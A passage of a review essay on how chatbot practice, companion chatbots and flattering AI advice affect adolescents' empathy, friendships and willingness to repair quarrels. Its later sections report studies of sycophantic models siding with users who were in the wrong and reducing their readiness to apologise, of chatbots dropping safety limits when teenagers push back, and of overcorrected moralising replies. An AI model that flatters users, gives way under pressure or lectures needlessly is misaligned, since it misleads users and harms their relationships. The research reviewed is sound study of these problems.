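To measure progress outside the app, the researchers filmed each participant in a 20-minute conversation with a human partner before and after the four weeks, and independent raters scored the videos. In the Noora group, the share of appropriate empathetic replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94%, while the waiting-list group barely changed. This is direct evidence that practice with a chatbot can carry over to conversation with a person.

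The study tested a narrow skill in a small group. A waiting list controls for the passage of time and for taking the test twice, but not for the encouragement of being in a programme or the effort people make when they know what the researchers hope to see. A human coach, or a worksheet with the same 200 statements, might have worked as well. Participants ranged from 11-year-olds to people in their thirties, and 15 users are too few to show whether teenagers gained as much as adults.

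A second study followed three autistic interns, aged 19 to 22, at a hospital. The researchers started them on Noora at different times, so that an improvement soon after each start would suggest that the program caused it. Job coaches dropped remarks into ordinary conversation, for example about feeling overwhelmed, and noted the replies. One intern went from about 50% empathetic replies to between 75% and 100%. Another began at about 29% and also improved. The third improved clearly once he could dictate his answers to Noora, and reached 90%. These unprompted exchanges with people the interns worked with were closer to everyday life than a recorded test.

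Raters can count supportive sentences, but they cannot see whether the speaker understood the other person. Someone who has learned to say "that sounds really hard" after any complaint will score well without having worked out what was hard about it. *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, also objects that the program trains only one side of the conversation and treats non-autistic signals of empathy as the standard. The post is a critic's commentary and offers no data of its own, but the objection is fair. Perspective-taking between friends goes both ways, and the trial did not measure whether the other person got any better at understanding the autistic speaker. In the program's defence, Dolan notes that it is for people who have asked for this kind of help. Lynn Koegel, who leads the project, also says that it is not meant to replace a friend.

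### Rehearsal and staged quarrels

Noora's users respond to one remark at a time, but in a quarrel each reply changes what the other person does next. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system for practising quarrels, with GPT-4 playing the opponent. It draws on a theory that sorts what people say in a conflict mainly into interests (what each side needs), rights (what the rules allow) and power (threats). Threats tend to provoke threats, so according to the theory, people should talk about interests and make proposals.

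The researchers first had to keep the simulated opponent from giving in too soon. When they only prompted the language model to simulate a conflict, the opponent soon began offering solutions, even if the user had offered none. When they had the model estimate at each step how close the quarrel was to a resolution, the opponent became too stubborn. The final system keeps that estimate but also plans each message by first choosing a type of move from the theory. The opponent relents only after the user has talked about interests several times. The system also shows the user alternative messages and how the conversation might have gone with each.

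Shaikh and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 40 American adults. All received a four-minute video and a written list of strategies, and half could also practise three conflicts with the system. Everyone then argued by text chat, without help, in a scenario they had not seen. They knew their opponent was a real person. The opponent was one of the researchers, who did not know which training each participant had received. The table shows how often participants made each type of move in ten messages.

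| Type of move | An example between friends | With Rehearsal | Video and list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | "Are you upset because I didn't ask you first?" | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposal | "What if we both go on Saturday?" | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Power | "Then I'm telling everyone what you said." | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Rights | "You promised, so you have to." | About 0 | 0.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. On a quiz about the theory, the Rehearsal group scored 13.8 out of 20 and the others 11.3, but this difference was not significant. Practice therefore seems to have changed participants' behaviour more than their knowledge of the theory. One participant who had only the video and list said the strategies were easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

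However, the human opponent was a researcher following a script based on the same theory as the software, who opened with an attack, retaliated against threats and yielded to repeated cooperation. Participants who had learned how the simulated opponent worked then met a person who behaved in the same way, which a real friend might not. The quarrel was also staged, and it took place immediately after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts. Participants could spend up to 25 minutes on training, but those with only a short video and a list had less to do, so some of Rehearsal's advantage may come from extra time on the subject.

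Two people in the Rehearsal group did fairly well on the quiz but mentioned interests only once in the quarrel. One explained that the other person had been rude from the start and said, "I did not want them to get their way." Such a person has the skill but does not want to use it, like a teenager who knows what the director can see and moves the golf ball anyway.

### Few trials with teenagers

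Practising with software is older than today's chatbots. *Lilo* (2026), which presents a space where children can practise online communication with several simulated characters, describes some earlier systems. In *FearNot!*, children watched animated bullying and advised the victim as an invisible friend, so they had to think about someone else's position without being involved themselves. Another system held conversations with autistic teenagers and gave them immediate feedback on their non-verbal behaviour.

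Recent projects use language models, but few of them provide the kind of evidence that Noora does. *SocialWise* (2026) is a demonstration of role-play and feedback for autistic people, and visitors can complete a cycle in under three minutes. In the much larger *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants replied to simulated people with troubles, and some received personalised feedback from an AI coach. The researchers collected 2,904 conversations at three per participant, which implies 968 participants. Better replies to simulated people would not by themselves show better replies to real people.

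Classrooms would be the obvious place to reach teenagers, but *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) notes that few studies have used simulated role-play in real classes. Its own experiment compared different ways for 25 psychotherapy students to review a practice session, and did not compare practice with no practice. For teenagers who are not autistic, the evidence for these tools therefore comes mostly from other groups.

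### Practice with nothing at stake

That case is still good. Few teenagers get 200 chances in a month to respond to someone's bad news and get feedback on each reply, and fewer still could ask a friend to repeat the same quarrel three times. When a real conversation goes wrong, the friend seldom explains which sentence caused the problem. An anxious teenager may avoid difficult conversations and so never find out that some of them go well. For that teenager, the only alternative to practising with a chatbot may be not practising at all. None of these trials selected participants for social anxiety, so this last benefit is plausible but untested.

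The user, like the software, has little to lose in the quarrel, which makes the practice safe but also limits it. Giving way over which film to see is easy if nobody is going to the cinema. The user can apologise perfectly without changing any plans or waiting until Monday to find out whether the apology worked. To extend Rubio-Fernández's comparison, a tennis player can improve a backhand by hitting against a wall, but gets no practice against an opponent who is trying to win. Noora's results suggest that the skills practised this way are worth having, but they don't show whether users get better at dealing with people who have plans of their own.

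Choosing the right outcome measure could settle much of this. Quiz scores are a poor guide, since training with Rehearsal changed participants' behaviour without clearly improving their scores. Self-ratings are also a poor guide. Participants trained with Rehearsal made fewer threats in the staged quarrel than the others did, but afterwards rated themselves as more forceful than the others rated themselves. Counts of supportive phrases are better, but they cannot show whether a speaker understands the other person or is following a formula.

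For a more telling measure, researchers could privately ask one teenager after a conversation what she had wanted and how she had felt, then ask the other, who had practised with a chatbot, to guess her answers. If the practice teaches only phrases, the trained teenager will sound kinder but guess no better. To test whether any improvement holds when something is at stake, researchers could then have the two divide real money after a disagreement, or choose an activity they will actually do together. Friends could report months later whether quarrels ended differently. The comparison group should spend the same amount of time practising with a classmate, because a comparison with teenagers on a waiting list can show only that practising with a chatbot is better than not practising.

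## Teenagers' preference for a chatbot that talks like a friend

Noora and Rehearsal make their users work at a conversation, but a teenager who tells a chatbot about a bad day usually wants comfort. The way the chatbot talks may then matter more than its advice. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied this with 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children each read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

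One chatbot has a relational style, with language that expresses affection, personal feeling and commitment. The other has a transparent style, with supportive language that makes clear the software is not human and has no feelings.

### Two replies to a bad day at school

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.5 write both conversations, playing a best friend in the first and a caring assistant in the second. Each is about 175 words long, and both end with the student deciding to talk to the group the next day.

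| | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| About its own feelings | "I care" | "AI doesn't experience feelings" |
| About speaking to the group | "sharing them could really help" | "Clearly explaining how being overlooked affected you" could help |
| Last words | "I've got your back no matter what happens" | Clear expression often leads to better group work |

A girl who makes a friend a promise like the one at the end of the relational conversation may have to take her friend's side against classmates she likes, and she will expect the same loyalty when she needs it. The chatbot has no classmates to offend and requires no support in return. It also makes the promise without hearing the rest of the group's account of the afternoon.

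### What the adolescents and parents chose

Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% thought both equally good. These figures leave out 27 adolescents who did not want to chat with either and four who were unsure. With them included, about 60% chose the relational chatbot.

Parents, who were choosing for their child, were more cautious. Of these parents, 53.4% chose the relational chatbot and 28.8% chose the transparent one. Part of the difference from the adolescents may come from the wording of the question. The adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' answer options described the relational chatbot as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the transparent one as the honest "helper" chatbot. The word "honest" may have made parents reluctant to reject the transparent chatbot.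 Even so, more than half chose the "best-friend" chatbot, often with a lonely or anxious child in mind.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The last column gives the difference measured in standard deviations, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
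| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Older children in the robot experiments were more sceptical than younger ones, but in this narrower age range, age was unrelated to how human-like the chatbots seemed. Older participants did trust the relational chatbot slightly less (r = −0.15). Boys rated it a little higher than girls did on all five scales.

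### Whether the two styles were equally helpful

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, based on a test in which the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But a non-significant result would not show that the styles were equal, and this difference is larger than the one in trust, which they report as significant. With 284 participants, a difference of 0.41 is more than four times its standard error, so a simple comparison of the two averages would leave little doubt that adolescents found the relational chatbot more helpful.

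The discrepancy probably comes from how Kim and colleagues adjusted for participants' other characteristics, such as age. They used analysis of covariance. In *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)*, Schneider, Avivi-Reich and Mozuraitis (2015) warn that when the same people rate two things, researchers using this method must first centre the adjusting variable by subtracting the group's average from each person's value. Common statistics programs do not do this for them. Without centring, the program estimates the difference between the chatbots for somebody whose value is zero. If the variable is age, the estimate is for somebody aged zero, although the study's youngest participants were 11.

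Kim and colleagues do not say whether they centred their variables, but their results suggest they did not. The difference in human-likeness is the largest in the table when measured in standard deviations, yet its effect size in their main analysis is less than a tenth of the one for closeness. They ran seven further analyses of helpfulness, each adjusting for one more characteristic. The relational chatbot's advantage was significant in four of the seven, including the one that adjusted for use of companion apps.

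The researchers recommend that designers make chatbots transparent, partly because transparency seemed to reduce the illusion of a human partner without making the chatbot less helpful. On these figures, though, participants did find the transparent chatbot less helpful. Its score of 3.88 is still good, so the recommendation may be sound.

### Other differences between the conversations

It is less clear what the adolescents disliked about the transparent chatbot. It mentions only once, near the beginning, that AI has no feelings, but its tone is cooler throughout, with references to "many students" and "research". Participants may have disliked this impersonal tone rather than the chatbot's honesty. They already knew that both chatbots were AI because the survey introduced them that way.

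To separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the reminder that AI has no feelings, researchers would need four conversations: warm and cool versions, each with and without the reminder. The most important missing combination is a warm chatbot that also reminds the user what it is, because disclosure laws require the reminder but don't require an impersonal tone.

The student's lines differ too. In the relational conversation, the student has had an "awful" day, feels unimportant and later thanks the chatbot. In the transparent one, the day "wasn't good", and the student worries about seeming annoying and never thanks the chatbot. A reader could prefer the relational chatbot simply because the student talking to it seems comforted.

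The two chatbots' advice also differs slightly. The transparent chatbot, which the adolescents liked less, suggests that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the relational one doesn't mention the classmates' intentions. This matters for intention-based reciprocity because a student who thinks the others ignored her on purpose has more reason to be cold to them the next day.

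Reading a conversation is also very different from having one. The participants had not themselves just been ignored by classmates, and they read only five or six short replies from each chatbot. After a month of daily use, teenagers might tire of the constant praise or come to depend on it.

Kim and colleagues' participants could not choose a person either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the result in its title across four studies, so liking a chatbot's words does not imply wanting them in place of a friend's. A preference for a chatbot is also different from a norm about what friends owe each other. A boy may enjoy a chatbot that never needs anything from him and still think that a friend who listened to him for an hour deserves an hour in return. Kim and colleagues' experiment cannot show that the relational style changes what participants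 expect of friends or feel they owe them, because the researchers did not ask about either.

### Which adolescents preferred the relational chatbot

Kim and colleagues also compared the adolescents who preferred each style, and the table shows how those who preferred the relational chatbot differed from the others. Most of the measures are scaled so that a reference group has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The last column gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in a measure that is associated with the choice of chatbot.

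| Measure | Who answered | Compared with those who preferred the transparent chatbot | Compared with those who liked both equally | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | Parent | 5.3 points worse | 4.1 points worse | 5.3% |
| Relationships with peers | Parent | No significant difference | 4.1 points worse | 3.9% |
| Anxiety | Adolescent | 6.4 points higher | No significant difference | 4.6% |
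| Stress | Adolescent | 4.2 points higher | No significant difference | 2.8% |
| Social isolation | Adolescent | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.4% |
| Depressive symptoms | Parent | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1.8% |

The abstract says that adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family and peer relationships and more stress and anxiety than both other groups, but only the result for family relationships fully supports this claim.

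These differences are modest. In a random pair with one adolescent from each preference group, the one who preferred the relational chatbot would have the worse family relationships about 65% of the time. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%. Only about 35 adolescents chose the transparent chatbot, which also limits the comparison with that group.

Most of the teenagers preferred the relational chatbot. Their average anxiety score was 51.3, which is close to normal, so they were not a troubled minority. The unusual group was the small one that preferred the transparent chatbot, with an average of 44.9. The result could equally well be summarized as showing that unusually calm adolescents with good families can do without a chatbot that says it cares.

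Kim and colleagues say in their discussion that the relational style increases closeness, trust and the impression of humanness, especially among vulnerable young people. Their own correlations give little support for a stronger effect in this group. The quality of adolescents' peer relationships was almost unrelated to how they rated the relational chatbot, with no correlation above 0.08 in either direction. Stressed adolescents felt slightly closer to it (r = 0.13). Adolescents with worse relationships chose this chatbot more often, but they do not seem to have been more deceived by it.

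### Why loneliness may come first

The family problems that parents reported could easily have influenced how the participants reacted to these two conversations. The reactions did not cause the problems, because a 15-minute survey cannot damage family relationships. According to the theory of social compensation, people whose relationships leave them lonely or anxious look to technology for what they are missing. A promise always to listen means more to someone who feels ignored at home than to someone with two attentive parents and a best friend nearby.

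Other research also suggests that distress can come before the habit of using technology for company and escape. Kim and colleagues cite a study that followed young adolescents over time, in which anxiety and depression at 13 predicted a stronger tendency to use technology this way later on.

The order of events is still uncertain, because more than half of the participants (58%) had used a companion app before they took the survey. Using one may have led some of them to spend less time with friends, become lonelier and come to like the way such apps talk. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for whether participants had ever used a companion app, the links with family relationships, peer relationships and anxiety remained. But that yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a teenager who tried an app once from one who talks to it every night.

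Something else could also explain both. A tense household, for example, might make a child anxious and leave nobody with time to explain how chatbots work. Social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness, had one of the weakest links with the choice of chatbot, possibly because Kim and colleagues used a questionnaire designed for adults. Surveys and longer trials are needed to find out whether using companion chatbots makes young people lonelier over time.

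### The same words from a person and from a machine

The adolescents knew they were comparing chatbots that used different wording. Other researchers have kept the wording the same and changed who or what people believe wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) told participants that a reply to their own emotional experience came from either a person or an AI, although an AI wrote all the replies. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, when people thought a human had written the reply, they considered it more empathetic and supportive, and it made them feel better.

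Zhao (2025) repeated the first of these studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while, supposedly, another participant or an AI wrote back. In the original study of 725 people, whose average age was 28, those told the reply came from an AI rated it 0.34 standard deviations lower. Zhao used a newer language model and an older group of 272 people, and found a difference of 0.47. Participants still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, whether they thought a person or an AI had written them.

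In Zhao's data, the label made a small and not significant difference to people's ratings of how well the reply showed understanding, and a larger difference to their ratings of shared feeling and care. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. British teenagers who use AI companions make a similar distinction, saying that the systems can think or understand but cannot feel. The relational chatbot's most attractive lines, about caring and being proud, are thus the kind that adults discount most when they come from a machine.

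People can feel some closeness to a partner they know is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students aged 18 to 35 exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. Either real students or a language model playing fictional ones had written the partner's answers in advance. When participants thought the partner was a person and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the model's characters than to the real students, apparently because the characters revealed more about themselves. When participants knew the partner was an AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but some closeness still developed.

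None of these experiments tested adolescents. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, the label affected older participants more, so 12-year-olds might discount a machine's sympathy less than adults do. Researchers could test this by showing adolescents only the relational conversation and telling half of them that a classmate had written the replies.

### Care that costs the giver nothing

In *Empathy as a predictive signal*, Perry (2026) proposes that people use a person's empathy to judge how close the relationship is and whether that person will stand by them in future. Empathy that takes little effort or is automated is a poorer guide, so adults may discount a machine's sympathy.

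An hour on the phone is stronger evidence of friendship than a kind text, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a girl thinks there is a 50% chance that a new classmate will become a real friend. Eight in ten future friends would spend an hour on the phone with her after a bad day, but only one in ten acquaintances would. After such a call, her estimate of the chance of friendship rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A kind text takes ten seconds, so perhaps nine in ten future friends would send one, but so would eight in ten acquaintances. After a text, her estimate rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

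*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in experiments that varied how much effort people put into telling a story and responding to it. But the German students felt close to invented characters whose confessions took nobody any effort. People evidently respond to the effort they imagine, and they imagine it when they think a person is speaking.

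The chatbot's promise to be there at any time is more likely to be kept than the same promise from a 14-year-old with homework and a bedtime, at least while the company keeps the service running. But the girl learns nothing about herself from the promise, because the chatbot would make it to anybody. Sullivan thought that children learn from a chum that someone values them in particular, and a friend who gives up an evening for one person and not for another provides evidence of that.

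A friend's care also gives you chances to give something back. When Amy, the student whose parents were divorcing, spent her weekends with Mary's family, she could see when Mary was tired or had troubles of her own. Sooner or later it would be Amy's turn to listen, whereas a teenager who confides in a chatbot never has occasion to support it in return.

The counterargument is that feeling heard does people good whatever its source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, although the advantage shrank when people thought an AI was responsible. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, argue that such messages could improve people's lives, partly because AI can express empathy without the biases that affect humans. An unpopular teenager may get very little sympathy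 from classmates. According to Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), one in four young people who had discussed social or emotional problems with AI said that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

The relief a teenager gets from talking to a chatbot at two in the morning is real. But a chatbot can make them feel better without teaching them anything about friendship.

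Comfort could still help with the learning indirectly. In both of Kim and colleagues' conversations, the student decides to speak to the group, and a calmer student will probably do that better. But the relief could also make speaking to the group seem unnecessary. Desmond Ong, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, calls this kind of habit "emotional offloading" and compares it to letting AI write one's essays. According to the article, loneliness is unpleasant but motivates people to look for company, so easing it may also weaken that motivation. Nobody has yet measured which of these effects is stronger in teenagers.

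How much a teenager loses by turning to a chatbot for sympathy probably depends on who else is available. A boy with nobody to ring loses little, because he would otherwise get no sympathy at all. A girl with a close friend may lose more, and so may the friend. If the girl takes every bad day to a chatbot because she does not want to be a burden, her friend never gets the chance to show that she would get out of bed to answer the phone.

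## Flattering advice and the willingness to repair a quarrel

A girl who tells a chatbot that a quarrel with a friend has spoiled her day may get sympathy and a judgement about who was at fault, but the chatbot has only her account to go on. If it tells her she did nothing wrong, she has less reason to apologise.

### What teenagers practise when they make up

*The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features* describes conflict as more frequent in adolescence than at other times of life. Conflicts help young people understand their own needs, other people's feelings and intentions, and the rules of getting along, but frequent arguments can damage a relationship and the mental health of the people in it. Laursen's review of research on adolescent conflict, however, found no dramatic changes in how people behave in conflicts as they mature, but consistent differences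 between relationships and settings. Teenagers do report more conflict with peers than nine- and ten-year-olds, although they also favour more cooperative ways of settling it.

Laursen explains such conflicts in terms of interdependence and equity, meaning that people in a relationship need each other and want a fair exchange. A boy who shouts at his brother will still have a brother, but if he shouts at a friend, he may have to repair the friendship.

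Suppose the boy posts a video of his friend singing badly, and the friend stops replying. To repair the friendship, the boy has to work out why the joke hurt and apologise before he knows whether his friend will accept. The friend has to judge whether the boy meant any harm, and then give up the chance to get even. This is much like having to risk sending coins again in a trust game after cooperation has broken down. *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* notes that unresolved conflicts tend to recur and that frustration builds up, though there is much less research on teenage couples than on married ones.

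A teenager whose classmates are bullying her doesn't owe them an apology, and a chatbot that tells her so is not flattering her. Sycophancy means agreeing with users more than is warranted, so researchers who want to measure it need an independent judgment of who was in the wrong.

### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models were given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. The votes provided an independent judgment of each writer's behavior, and in all 2,000 posts the voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models were also given general requests for advice and statements about harmful acts, such as forging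 a supervisor's signature.

| Material | Number of texts | Humans who affirmed the user's action | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points higher |
| Disputes in which voters blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

In one dispute, somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

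The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap was wider on requests for advice, where the models were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, which gives figures from the study's charts. The average model therefore affirmed the user about 87% of the time on these requests, more than twice as often as people did. In the disputes, the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so the model a teenager uses matters a good deal.

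These rates cover only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly did not. The median model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. A chatbot that usually avoids taking sides could still get a high score based on the few replies in which it takes one.

In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training models to satisfy users predictably makes them agree too much, but questions the comparison with humans. Meng points out, in a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real social life, where they flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues answer in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right for software with so many roles. They chose people with no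 stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They say it is an open question whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often.

For a teenager, that open question is the important one, because the alternative to a chatbot is usually a friend, not a panel of strangers. The friend may well say "you were totally right", but she may also have seen the quarrel, and she has to keep getting on with both sides.

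*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test that measures moral sycophancy, which is taking the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side that is. This could be especially bad for repairing quarrels. If two friends each describe their quarrel to a chatbot that does this, it will tell both that they were right, and each may wait for the other to apologise.

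### Newer models

The models in Cheng and colleagues' study are now old, and newer ones show signs of improvement. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. In a passage quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, the company suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when it has heard only one side of a story. After further training, Anthropic reported half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6.

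*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, which the paper counts as sycophancy. This definition is loose, since a sensible plan deserves more support than opposition. That explains how every model can count as sycophantic while Anthropic finds the problem in a quarter of relationship conversations. The paper found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

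Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents a training method, reports results for excessive criticism as well as sycophancy because of this risk. A teenager whose chatbot lectures her whenever she mentions a quarrel will probably switch to a more agreeable one.

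### What one conversation did to adults

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. Then they wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

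In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that disapproved of what they had done. In one pair of sample conversations, the user had decided not to invite a sibling to something. The sycophantic chatbot praised how the user had communicated the decision, while the other called the exclusion unjustified and brought up the sibling's point of view.

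The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
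| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, as one would expect, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about invented ones. In real conflicts, willingness to make amends fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the published margin of error. Cheng and colleagues express this as a reduction of roughly 10%, which refers to the willingness rating, not the number of apologies.

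People's willingness to make amends changed about half as much as their sense of being right. People can be sure they were right and still apologise to keep the friend.

The messages participants wrote come closer to real behaviour. After the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one. But the flatmate was imaginary and nobody was going to read the messages, which made apologising easier than it would be in real life.

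*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same measures and gives their wording, which includes "I should apologize for what happened". Agreeing with that statement is not quite the same as intending to apologise, and a person may agree with it and still not apologise.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the replies, and found that the sycophantic ones were much less likely to mention the other person's perspective. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits what researchers know about perspective-taking, which people often neglect unless something prompts them, as a flattering reply does not.

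### Flattery compared with what?

All three experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the gap in willingness to apologise came from flattery reducing it and how much from criticism increasing it. The third experiment also did not establish who was at fault, so a chatbot instructed to disapprove may have made some participants feel guilty when they had done nothing wrong.

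A later experiment suggests that the choice of comparison matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Among 1,099 adults, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is a reason to doubt that one flattering conversation turns people against their friends, but it does not contradict the earlier result, because blaming a friend is different from being unwilling to apologise.

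Knowing that the adviser is a machine does not seem to protect people from its flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted the AI adviser less than the supposed human, but its flattery affected their judgement about as much. A warm tone made no detectable difference to their judgement either, so the effect seems to come from the adviser's agreement, and a chatbot with impersonal language could do the same harm.

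Explicit warnings do little better. In the experiment on warning labels, 2,610 adults talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, and some of them saw a warning banner. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in its integrity by 0.18 standard deviations. It raised their willingness to make amends by only 0.06, which was not significant. A small benefit remains possible, because the margin of error includes effects up to 0.17, slightly above the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

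### From adults to teenagers

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with minors. Education Week (2026) reports that Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, thinks the implications could be more serious for children and teenagers, because friction is sometimes essential to social development. The article also quotes Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher in New York, who has noticed that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support become less willing to sort out problems with each other. That is one teacher's impression, and her pupils are only about eight or nine. Children who already find quarrels hard may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

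There is reason to expect a stronger effect in teenagers. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, sycophancy had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective. Most British users of AI companions believe that a chatbot can think but not feel, and a teenager who believes this could easily take the chatbot for an impartial judge.

There are also reasons to expect flattering advice to have a weaker effect on teenagers than on adults. An adult who falls out with a former colleague may never see that person again, whereas a teenager usually has to face the friend in class the next morning. Other friends will have opinions, and some of them saw what happened. All of this could reduce the chatbot's influence.

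Teenagers can also argue with a chatbot until it gives way. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in more than 32,000 conversations, with a language model playing users aged 13 to 17. In tests without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager, failures to maintain limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse became 10 to 12 percentage points more common when the simulated teenager pushed back after the chatbot had set a limit. The study did not test verdicts on quarrels, but chatbots may well give way under similar pressure over who should apologise.

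A single conversation is also a poor model of habitual use. In their other study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or to a group without AI. Those with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong) was no lower. The study found no sign that flattery makes people steadily more self-righteous, though three weeks may be too short to detect such a change.

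### The case that chatbots replace hard conversations

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues worry more about the conversations that teenagers do not have because of AI advice than about any single piece of that advice. They make this argument in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, and two of the co-authors are high-school students aged 16 and 17. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes the argument's two parts.

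In "relational displacement", teenagers talk to AI instead of to people. Teenagers told the researchers about peers who looked for a chatbot's validation after arguing with a partner. If that settles the matter for the teenager, the couple may never discuss it. In "maladaptive relational learning", teenagers get used to instant replies and constant validation, and come to expect the same from friends and partners. Susana Ortega, a student co-author, said that someone who is always fully satisfied has no experience of learning from obstacles.

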